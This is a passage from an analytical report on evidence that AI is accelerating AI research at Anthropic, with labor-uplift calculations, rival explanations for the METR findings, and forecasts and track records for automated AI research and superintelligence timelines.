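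Outsiders can check the scores of public models and refit the trend, but they can't check the guess of 80% because Anthropic redacted the reasons for it. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Anthropic also redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. The claim about training compute rests on company data too. The published part of the assessment is therefore much stronger evidence that Anthropic sped up than it is for any claim about why.

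The hidden evidence may also be inconclusive. METR writes that much of it had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organizations were unsure how to combine it. dprkay notes that one of the 11 Anthropic researchers quoted named hiring as the biggest factor, and another named it as one of the two biggest. Another researcher favored an explanation unrelated to AI, but Anthropic redacted it.

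Anthropic's reason for the redactions is believable, since a method that speeds up its research would presumably speed up a competitor's. But a company about to sell shares also has an interest in appearing to make fast progress. METR's independence offers some protection against this, and METR could have objected if the redactions had made its conclusions misleading. For now, readers have to trust METR's judgment on the causes.

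### From doubled progress to labor uplift

Ajeya Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and hasn't seen the redacted evidence. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) argues in three steps that if AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up human researchers by much more than a factor of two.

**Better algorithms have to arrive 2 to 3 times as fast.** If training compute grows at its old rate, algorithms have to supply all the extra growth in effective compute. Let s be the share of growth that algorithms normally supply and a the factor by which algorithmic progress speeds up:

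s × a + (1 − s) = 2, so a = 1 + 1/s

Algorithmic progress has to triple if it normally supplies half the growth, or speed up 2.5 times if it supplies two-thirds. Cotra widens the range to 2 to 3 times because the size of the speedup and AI's share of it are both uncertain. These figures assume that growth in training compute didn't speed up, as METR found.

**That takes 4 to 9 times the labor.** Cotra assumes that labor and experimental compute matter equally:

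algorithmic progress = labor^0.5 × experimental compute^0.5

If experimental compute also stays on its old trend, labor uplift has to be the square of the speedup, so it ranges from 4x for a 2x speedup to 9x for a 3x speedup.

This step depends on how well labor can replace compute. With an elasticity of substitution of 2.58, the higher of Whitfill and Wu's two estimates, the range is only about 3 to 6. With an elasticity of 0.5, no amount of labor could more than double algorithmic progress, so AI couldn't have doubled overall progress unless algorithms normally supply all of it. If the bottleneck is that severe, either METR's estimate is too high or something besides labor caused the speedup.

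**Harder ideas raise the requirement to about 10.** Faster progress uses up the easier ideas sooner. Before AI helped, hiring and growing compute made up for this and kept progress steady. Hiring hasn't sped up much, so Cotra assumes that labor uplift has to keep growing just to hold progress at its new pace.

For example, suppose algorithmic efficiency normally grows 2.7-fold a year, and AI has made it grow 2.5 times as fast for six months. Efficiency is then about one doubling ahead of where it would have been. If each doubling cuts the growth rate by 24%, as in the earlier example with β at 0.4, researchers need about 1.8 times more labor to make up for it:

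2.5² × 1.8 ≈ 11

If efficiency normally grows sixfold a year, the same calculation gives about 18. Cotra calls the figure of 10 very uncertain.

The figure is close to the 12-fold speedup that some Anthropic employees report, but this is weak support because employees' reports have been unreliable before. Kwa's estimate of 2.5 is much lower, but it covers an earlier quarter and counts only coding agents.

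Cotra compares an uplift of 10 to putting researchers in a bubble where ten days pass for every day outside. Hiring ten times as many people would achieve far less, because they would have to coordinate and would duplicate one another's work.

The result is most sensitive to the number it starts from. If algorithms normally supply half of progress and AI causes the whole acceleration, the first two steps give:

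| Overall speedup | Speedup of algorithmic progress | Labor uplift needed at the start |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3× (METR's low value) | 1.6× | 2.6× |
| 1.4× (all developers included) | 1.8× | 3.2× |
| 2× (METR's estimate) | 3× | 9× |
| 3× (METR's high value) | 5× | 25× |

When squared, a modest disagreement about the pace of progress becomes a tenfold disagreement about labor uplift. METR wouldn't be surprised by any of these speedups, so we can't tell from the assessment alone whether researchers work three times as fast or more than twenty times as fast.

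Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, splits the feedback loop into three links and uses the same evidence to judge whether the loop could sustain itself. The first link is from more capable AI to more research labor, and Davidson now thinks it is much stronger than it seemed. The second, from more labor to more research, also looks somewhat stronger than expected, because progress doubled without running into a shortage of compute. Davidson's estimate of the third, from more research to more capable AI, rises only slightly.

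The evidence on the middle link rules out only the most severe bottlenecks. Compute could still become the limit when AI supplies 100 times the labor instead of 10. Much algorithmic progress may also depend on ever larger training runs, and Anthropic's have kept growing. Davidson concludes that progress may or may not keep accelerating. Even if it doesn't, Davidson expects full automation to make it two to three times as fast.

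### Other explanations and what they predict for 2027

METR's explanation has several alternatives, and they make different predictions. By dprkay's reading of METR's graph, AECI now rises by about 29 points a year, which implies an earlier rate of about 15.

| Explanation | What it predicts for 2027 |
|---|---|
| AI speeds up research, and better AI speeds it up more | AECI gains more than 29 points, even if compute stays on its old trend |
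| Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks | AECI gains about 29 points, but tests of real work and brand-new benchmarks improve more slowly |
| One new model family caused a jump | AECI returns to about 15 points a year until the next such family |
| Anthropic scaled up reinforcement learning later than OpenAI | AECI stays near 29 points a year and doesn't speed up again |
| Anthropic gave its researchers more compute | Progress speeds up or slows down with the research compute budget |
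| A year is too short to show a trend | The rate drifts back toward 15 as more models come out |

**Benchmark tuning.** AECI consists of tests with clear answers, and companies can model training tasks on them. dprkay adds that developers build new benchmarks in response to what the latest models can do, which might make the index look straighter than real progress. Tuning could explain why models do so much better on benchmarks than on Epoch AI's own work. It explains a sudden acceleration less well, because it inflates the growth rate only if companies do more of it than before. METR also saw evidence other than benchmarks, though readers can't judge how strong it was.

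**A jump from one model family.** In spring 2026 Anthropic introduced Mythos, a family of models larger than its Opus models. A bigger model can raise the frontier once even if the company is improving its methods no faster than before. Mowshowitz acknowledges that the public models alone can be read this way, as one step up at Mythos with much the same slope before and after. But the unreleased models in METR's data also lie above the old trend, and including them raises the estimated acceleration from about 1.7 to 1.9.

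A jump can still explain part of the rise. When dprkay fitted a jump at Mythos together with a change of slope, progress after the jump was 1.63 times as fast as before. Starting the change of slope ten weeks later, to give researchers time to start using Mythos, gave 1.69. These are rough fits to a few points, but they suggest that a real change in pace accounts for most of METR's figure. dprkay guesses that progress was about 1.5 times as fast for much of 2026 and reached 2 times only recently.

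Opus models have recently improved even faster than Mythos models, at about 35 points a year. This pace can't last, or Opus would soon overtake the larger Mythos models. Anthropic may be training the smaller models on output from the larger ones, which would let Opus catch up quickly and then slow down.

**Late reinforcement learning.** On nostalgebraist's reading of the trends, Anthropic may simply have benefited from reasoning models later than OpenAI did. If coding agents had caused a second speedup, the frontier should now be moving four times as fast as it did before either speedup, and it isn't. But Anthropic released its first reasoning model in early 2025, and this explanation doesn't cover why the benefit appeared only at the end of that year.

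**More research compute.** METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, but companies also use compute for experiments. Tadepalli (2026) argues in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* that when AI makes researchers more productive, a company has a strong reason to give them more compute to test their ideas. Tadepalli uses the same formula as Kwa, labor^0.55 × compute^0.45.

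Suppose algorithmic progress has tripled. If only labor changed, labor uplift would have to be 7.4. If compute for experiments rose in step with labor, both would have to rise only threefold, and labor would account for 55% of the speedup. As a rough check, if that split applies to the 80% that METR credits to AI, AI's share falls to:

0.80 × 0.55 = 44%

Tadepalli also puts it below 50%. But AI may have indirectly caused some of the rest, since Anthropic would have had less reason to buy the extra compute without AI. The distinction matters more for the future than for the past, because Anthropic can keep this up only while it can pay for more chips, and a government that wanted to slow the company down could limit its research compute.

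METR's estimate of the new rate covers only one year, which is too short a period to confirm an acceleration. Earlier in 2026, Todd concluded in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that it was too early to tell. Todd's revenue figures show how total growth can speed up even when no company's growth does. OpenAI's revenue was growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's tenfold, so their combined growth rate rose as Anthropic became a larger share of the total. The same can happen to a capability frontier when a faster company takes the lead, but METR's figure of 1.9 compares Anthropic only with its own past, so it avoids this problem. Noise is a more serious worry, since the result depends on a few models and some reasonable methods give a figure near 1.

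Given these objections, the true figure is more likely to be below 2 than above it, but none of them explains the whole acceleration well. A speedup of about 1.5, with AI responsible for roughly half of it or more, fits the public evidence.

In 2027, AECI alone may not reveal the cause of the acceleration. A continued rise of 29 points a year would fit either late reinforcement learning or growing help from AI that only just makes up for new ideas getting harder to find. OpenAI is a better test because it got its gains from reasoning models in 2024 and now has coding agents about as good as Anthropic's. If agents are the main cause, OpenAI's progress should speed up a second time. Its recent progress in pre-training may be an early sign of this, although larger training runs could also explain it.

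## What forecasters conclude, and how well they have done

To get a date, a forecaster has to combine the growth of compute, the gains from better algorithms, a scale of ability and the feedback from AI into research. The AI Futures Project, led by former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, does this in public and revises its forecasts every few months, so outsiders can see which assumptions moved the date. The group is best known for *AI 2027*, a scenario from April 2025 in which AI takes over AI research during 2027 and becomes superintelligent (much better than the best people at virtually every cognitive task) that same year. Eli Lifland explains in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that the authors knew of no good scenario that followed events all the way through.

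### From trends to a date

The group's current model, introduced in December 2025, starts with effective compute. It uses METR's time horizons to estimate how much effective compute would produce an Automated Coder, an AI so useful that a company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software.

The model also includes "research taste", the judgment to choose experiments worth running, because writing code quickly isn't enough to make an AI a good researcher. An AI with better taste learns more from the same compute, which raises effective compute and improves the taste of the next AI. SAR arrives when AI can replace the best human researchers at both coding and choosing experiments. Because the inputs are uncertain, a computer repeats the calculation many times, drawing each input from a range of plausible values, to produce a spread of dates.

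In April 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved Kokotajlo's median date for an Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028 because he had changed some of the forecast's inputs. He had cut his estimate of the doubling time of time horizons from 5.5 months to 4. He had also lowered the 80% time horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him so much.

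A simple version of the calculation separates the two changes. METR estimated a 50% horizon of about 12 hours for Opus 4.6 in February 2026. If its 80% horizon was a fifth of that, or 2.4 hours, and the doubling time stays constant, the dates are:

| Horizon needed | Doubling time | Doublings | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three working years | 5.5 months | 11.3 | April 2031 |
| Three working years | 4 months | 11.3 | November 2029 |
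| One working year | 4 months | 9.7 | May 2029 |

The faster doubling time makes the date 17 months earlier, and the lower requirement takes off another 6 months. Kokotajlo's own dates are even earlier because his model also allows each doubling to take less time than the last.

### How the dates moved

| Published | Forecast |
|---|---|
| April 2025 | Kokotajlo's median for an intelligence explosion is 2028 |
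| December 2025 | Kokotajlo's median for an Automated Coder is late 2029 |
| April 2026 | Kokotajlo's median for an Automated Coder is mid-2028 |
| August 2026 | Kokotajlo gives SAR a 50% chance of arriving before 2029 |
| November 2026 | All the authors expect SAR in 2027 and give TED-AI a 35–65% chance before 2028 |

Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* explained at the time that Kokotajlo's median had already slipped to 2028, but that he still considered 2027 the most likely single year. *AI 2027* was therefore never quite a forecast that everything would happen in 2027. The median can be later than the most likely year because the possible dates stretch much further into the future than into the past. Suppose the chance is 10% before 2027, 25% in 2027 and 15% in 2028, with the other 50% spread over many later years. The most likely year is then 2027, but the median is the end of 2028.

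When the group published later dates, the Guardian, the Washington Post and the Independent compared its previous most likely year with its new median, according to Longterm Wiki's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*. This comparison made the change look bigger than it was.

The December model put full coding automation three to five years later than the model behind *AI 2027* had. AI Futures Project attributed much of the difference to its lower estimate of how much AI would speed up research before it could fully automate coding. In August 2026, AI Futures Project added coding uplift and AI companies' revenue as evidence alongside time horizons, which made the dates only slightly earlier.

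### Criticism of the earlier models

In 2025 the pseudonymous writer titotal published the best-known critique of the models behind *AI 2027*. One of titotal's main objections was to the assumption that time horizons might grow faster than exponentially, with each doubling taking 10% less time than the last. titotal argued that little evidence supported this curve and that choosing it largely determined the models' forecasts in advance.

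The arithmetic supports the complaint. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months and AI needs a horizon of one working year, it reaches that horizon in about 34 months starting from 15 minutes, and in 39 months starting from 15 seconds. Starting with a horizon sixty times shorter delays the result by only five months, compared with 27 months if the doubling time were constant. Measurements of today's AI give the forecast little support, because its result depends so little on how capable AI is today.

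The December model replaced the ones titotal criticized, but the same assumption could still move its date for an Automated Coder by about two decades. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) calls time horizon too poorly defined to settle whether doublings get shorter, and prefers direct estimates of how much AI speeds up work. Its deliberately conservative model leaves out time horizons and gives a median of late 2032 for 99% automation of AI research. This was a sensible response to the uncertainty in February, although the author could not yet know how much progress at Anthropic would speed up.

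### Why the group moved SAR to 2027

METR's assessment of Anthropic influenced the November forecast more than any other single factor. Lifland and colleagues infer from the doubled pace of progress, and from METR's guess that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration, that AI alone has made progress 1.7 times as fast (close to 2^0.8). *AI 2027* placed that much acceleration five months later.

Their own model had made this look very unlikely. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version, Kokotajlo's, gave less than a 4% chance of a speedup of at least 1.7 by November 2026. In December, the group had moved its dates later, partly because it expected less help from AI before full automation, and METR's findings contradicted that expectation. Lifland and colleagues looked for the mistake in their model but reached no firm conclusion.

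They therefore used several simpler methods alongside the model:

| Method | Date for SAR |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend self-reported labor uplift exponentially | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in research uplift per ECI point | July or December 2027 |
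| Tom Davidson's simplified model of a software intelligence explosion | Sometime in 2027 |
| Keep only the simulations that match a 1.7-fold speedup in November 2026 | February 2027 |

**Research taste.** This method needs a starting level, a finish line and a speed. As an illustration, suppose AI's taste matched the median researcher's in September 2026 and the best researchers are three standard deviations better. To reach them by July 2027, AI would have to gain 3.6 standard deviations a year. If that speed is twice the old one, the other possibilities are:

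| Starting level | At twice the old speed | At 1.5 times | At the old speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median researcher | July 2027 | October 2027 | May 2028 |
| Two standard deviations lower | Early 2028 | July 2028 | June 2029 |
| Four standard deviations lower | August 2028 | April 2029 | Summer 2030 |

Allowing for doubts about METR's estimate of the speedup delays the forecast arrival of SAR by less than a year if AI already has the research taste of a median researcher, but by two years if it starts four standard deviations lower. That starting level is hard to measure. Anthropic's comparison of its models' research decisions with people's suggests it is high, while Epoch AI's tests of AI on Epoch's own work suggest it is lower.

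Anthropic employees' estimates of labor uplift rose from about 2x in late 2025 to 12x in October 2026. Taken at face value, that is one doubling every 4.3 months. If employees have always exaggerated threefold, the growth rate is the same and SAR arrives about seven months later, in early 2029. If they have started to exaggerate more, the true growth is slower and SAR arrives later still.

Lifland and colleagues kept only the existing model's simulations that matched the speedup implied by METR's report, and looked at when SAR arrived in them. This gave earlier dates than the straight-line method because the remaining simulations usually start with better taste, and because they include the further acceleration that automation would cause. They also tried requiring a speedup of 1.2 in May 2026. This gave later dates, because it implies that the speedup has been growing more slowly than in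 most simulations that match only the November speedup.

The February date deserves the least weight. A model that gave the observed speedup less than a 4% chance may simply be wrong, in which case its most extreme simulations aren't a good guide to the next year. Suppose a reader was 90% confident in the model and thought there was a 10% chance of some other explanation, such as a one-time jump or an error in METR's estimate, under which a report like METR's had a 30% chance. After the report, the two possibilities have weights of:

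0.9 × 0.04 = 0.036 and 0.1 × 0.30 = 0.030

Confidence in the model falls from 90% to about 55%. The simpler methods avoid this problem, but their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems because several rely on Anthropic's data about itself.

### An objection to the November forecast

*I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (Tadepalli, 2026) gives the most detailed reply. Tadepalli had largely endorsed METR's findings in an earlier article but later became less comfortable with that position.

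One criticism concerns the large labor uplift. Tadepalli calculates that if AI made every researcher seven times as fast, Anthropic should be willing to lose 98% of its researchers or 91% of its experimental compute rather than give up its best models. The 98% figure follows if research labor rises with the square root of headcount, because a sevenfold speedup is then equivalent to having 49 times the staff.

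OpenAI asked its researchers a question of this kind, and the median researcher would give up 40% of the team's headcount, or 30% of its compute, to use the best models instead of GPT-5.2. By the same calculation, that is a speedup of only about 1.3. This understates the total benefit of AI, because GPT-5.2 was already useful, and it describes OpenAI, not Anthropic. But people may think harder about a trade than about a number they enter in a Slack poll, and the gap between 1.3 and 12 is a good reason not to extrapolate from either figure.

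Tadepalli also points to Google DeepMind, which many observers had stopped counting among the leaders. Its new Gemini models do very well on benchmarks, even though its reported research automation looks more like OpenAI's than Anthropic's. If AI assistance now mainly determined who leads, a company with weaker internal models should have fallen further behind.

Perhaps most importantly, METR measured progress toward automating AI research, but not whether an automated AI researcher would quickly produce an AI that beats experts in law, medicine and every other field. Building such an AI might require data that companies can collect only slowly, by working in those fields. This objection applies much more to TED-AI than to SAR, and the group's lower confidence in TED-AI allows for some of it.

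### Other forecasts

Most of the prominent forecasters have changed their minds recently, so older figures can be misleading. At the start of 2026, Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers on a podcast, expected superintelligence to take at least most of a decade. In November, he wrote that he expects it by 2030 and considers 2027 plausible. He still believes that today's models learn poorly on the job. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026), he says this makes them less productive and calls it naive to think that GPT-6 could automate all white-collar work. His forecast depends on AI research being easier to automate than other jobs.

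In *Automating AI Research*, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark (2026) gave at least a 60% chance that AI able to build its own successor with no human involvement would exist by the end of 2028. The Decoder's *Anthropic co-founder maps out how recursive AI improvement could outpace the humans* reports that he gave a 30% chance by 2027. Together the figures imply a 43% chance in 2028 if it hasn't happened earlier. In October, Clark (2026) wrote in *In which I tell the IMF the Singularity has begun* that "we're in the early stages of the singularity", but he gave no new probability.

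Paul Christiano, who helped invent the technique of training AI on human ratings and recently joined OpenAI's board, puts the chance of superintelligence within a year at about one in three if companies don't slow down (Patel, *Paul Christiano*, 2026). Mowshowitz (*Quickly, There's No Time*, 2026) puts the chance of SAR in 2027 at somewhat below 50%, but would be surprised if nothing close to it existed by the end of 2028.

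Ege Erdil, now a researcher at Google DeepMind, argued in 2025 that AI would take decades to automate the economy. His latest forecasts, in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), are about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion produces AI better than any human expert before 2029, and a median date of 2040 for full automation. These forecasts are compatible because he considers the short route unlikely, and his median mostly reflects the longer one.

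Surveys give later dates, but their results go out of date quickly. The 2023 survey of AI researchers gave a median date of 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task, while the survey a year earlier gave 2060. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, published the first results from a standing panel of experts in November 2025. On average, the panel gave a 23% chance that AI in 2030 would best fit a "rapid" scenario, in which it outperforms any human software engineer and does years of research in days or weeks, and a 28% chance that it would best fit a "slow" scenario. These surveys all came before the agents of 2026, so they are weak evidence of how experts would answer now.

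| Forecaster | Endpoint | Date | Probability | Published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues | SAR | During 2027 | Likely | November 2026 |
| Lifland and colleagues | TED-AI | Before 2028 | 35–65% | November 2026 |
| Mowshowitz | SAR | During 2027 | Somewhat under 50% | November 2026 |
| Paul Christiano | Superintelligence | By November 2027 | About 33% | November 2026 |
| Clark | AI research with no human involvement | By the end of 2028 | 60% or more | May 2026 |
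| Patel | AI as good as the best experts in every field | By 2030 | Expected, no figure | November 2026 |
| Ege Erdil | AI better than any human expert, after an intelligence explosion | Before 2029 | About 20% | November 2026 |
| Ege Erdil | Full automation | 2040 | 50% | November 2026 |
| METR's simpler model | 99% automation of AI research | Late 2032 | 50% | February 2026 |
| Forecasting Research Institute's panel | "Rapid" scenario | 2030 | 23% | November 2025 |
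| AI researchers surveyed in 2023 | Machines outperform people at every task | 2047 | 50% | January 2024 |
| Ramez Naam | Self-sustaining intelligence explosion | No date | Feedback 5 to 10 times too weak | 2026 |
| Narayanan and Kapoor | Transformation of the economy | Decades | No figure | 2025 |

Olson (2026) reports in *AI pioneers warn of an "intelligence explosion"* that Geoffrey Hinton and other prominent researchers, including OpenAI's chief scientist, signed a white paper in September 2026. The white paper calls an intelligence explosion possible but far from certain, and doesn't offer a date.

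### What separates early dates from late ones

Forecasts differ partly because they have different endpoints. *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* (Williams, 2026) separates three claims that people often accept or reject together: AI will soon automate and accelerate AI research, this will quickly produce superintelligence, and superintelligence will transform the world soon after it arrives. Narayanan and Kapoor mainly dispute the speed of that transformation, because organizations adopt technology slowly. They could be right even if SAR arrives in 2027.

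**The strength of the feedback** explains most of the disagreement between Erdil and Kokotajlo, who gives superintelligence before 2029 more than a 50% chance. Erdil says they differ mainly in how much they believe in a software intelligence explosion. Suppose both thought there was a 75% chance that AI would fully automate AI research early enough to matter. Erdil's 20% would then imply a 27% chance that this automation leads to superintelligence in time. If Kokotajlo's figure were 55%, the implied chance would be 73%.

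The same assumption has a large effect on the date. Suppose AI can do all AI research by mid-2028, and the remaining distance to TED-AI would take five years at the pace of progress before AI helped:

| Pace after full automation | TED-AI arrives |
|---|---|
| 10 times as fast | End of 2028 |
| 3 times as fast | Early 2030 |
| Twice as fast | End of 2030 |
| No faster | Mid-2033 |

In this example, a weak feedback loop still produces TED-AI around 2030 if full automation alone gives the two- to threefold speedup that Davidson expects. A forecaster who expects TED-AI in 2040 must also think the remaining distance is longer, perhaps because AI needs experience from other fields or because compute growth slows.

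**A deliberate slowdown** would make every forecast milestone arrive later. Lifland and colleagues, Christiano and Mowshowitz all say their forecasts assume companies and governments don't hold AI back. If SAR has a 60% chance of arriving in 2027 without a slowdown, and there is a 25% chance of a slowdown that would delay it past that year, the overall chance of SAR arriving in 2027 is 45%.

The assumption also makes the forecasts harder to grade. Lifland and colleagues want companies to pause, and Christiano wants them to stop improving their algorithms until they can keep those algorithms from being stolen. If companies listen, SAR won't arrive on schedule, and nobody will know whether the original forecast was right.

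### Track records

Experts have usually underestimated how fast AI's test scores would rise. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked AI experts and superforecasters, people with excellent records on short-term questions, to forecast results on several AI benchmarks, and in 2025 it graded their answers. Across four questions, the superforecasters had given an average probability of 9.7% to what happened, and the experts 24.6%. AI reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. Superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance of this happening by then, and experts 8.6%.

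People who worried about rapid progress did only a little better on the same question. In a public exchange, Christiano gave an Olympiad gold by 2025 an 8% chance, and Yudkowsky gave it at least 16%. *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (Mowshowitz, 2026) comments that progress has exceeded the expectations even of people who thought it would be fast. The errors are all in the same direction, although events given an 8% chance sometimes happen, and four questions about AI benchmarks aren't independent tests, because one surprise about training methods can affect them all.

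Correcting for past errors can also go wrong. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra predicted that the best time horizon would be about 24 hours at the end of the year, with a range of roughly 15 to 40. Within weeks, METR estimated 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, more than twice the previous record of about five. The model solved 14 of METR's 19 longest software tasks at least once. Cotra wrote in Planned Obsolescence (2026) that her forecast already felt much too conservative, and guessed that the best time horizon would pass 100 hours by December.

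In November, METR put the best public models at up to 27 hours. By that measure, the forecast Cotra abandoned was almost exactly right, and its replacement looks too high. The comparison is imperfect because METR's newer tasks are harder, and Cotra was talking about the kind of tasks in the old set. She had also warned that the estimate for Opus 4.6 was very noisy, with a range from 5.3 to 66 hours. Still, the episode shows the risk of revising a forecast heavily after a single surprising measurement, as the AI Futures Project did to arrive at its November dates.

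*AI 2027* ran ahead of events. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, found that quantitative measures had advanced at about 65% of the predicted pace, and later raised this to about 75%. The scenario's takeoff, from full coding automation to superintelligence, runs from the start to the end of 2027, or 21 to 33 months after publication. At 65% of the pace, those dates become:

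21 / 0.65 = 32 months and 33 / 0.65 = 51 months

That is from late 2027 to mid-2029. At 75%, it would be from August 2027 to the end of 2028.

These averages include very different results. A critic quoted in the newsletter Second Thoughts pointed out that the group's own estimate put the speedup of research from AI at only 17% of what it had predicted for that point, while benchmark scores and data centers raised the average. AI companies' revenue was at 80% of the prediction and has since exceeded it. By November, the group considered the speedup five months ahead of the scenario. Either AI's contribution to research grew extremely fast in 2026 or one of the two estimates was very wrong, and the forecast for 2027 depends on which it was.

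Predictions about AI's effect on jobs have more often been too early. In 1965, the AI pioneer Herbert Simon predicted that within 20 years machines would be able to do any work a person can do. In 2016, Hinton said hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would be better than them within five years, but hospitals still employ radiologists. In March 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, predicted that AI would write 90% of code within three to six months. Claude was writing over 90% of Anthropic's own code in September 2026, about a year after his deadline.

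A forecast of SAR has features of both kinds of prediction. Coding and experiments resemble the tests on which AI has beaten expectations, but predicting that AI will replace a whole research staff is a prediction about a job. A forecaster who looks at only one record will probably be too confident. A reasonable way to combine the two records is to predict a date somewhat later than the trend lines give, while allowing a substantial chance that the trend lines are right.

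The end of 2027 will provide a useful but partial test of the strongest forecasts. Suppose a reader gives equal weight to two forecasters, one who puts the chance of TED-AI before 2028 at 65% and a skeptic who puts it at 10%. If TED-AI arrives by then, the reader should raise the first forecaster's weight to 87%. If it doesn't, and nobody has deliberately slowed AI down, the reader should raise the skeptic's weight to 72%.
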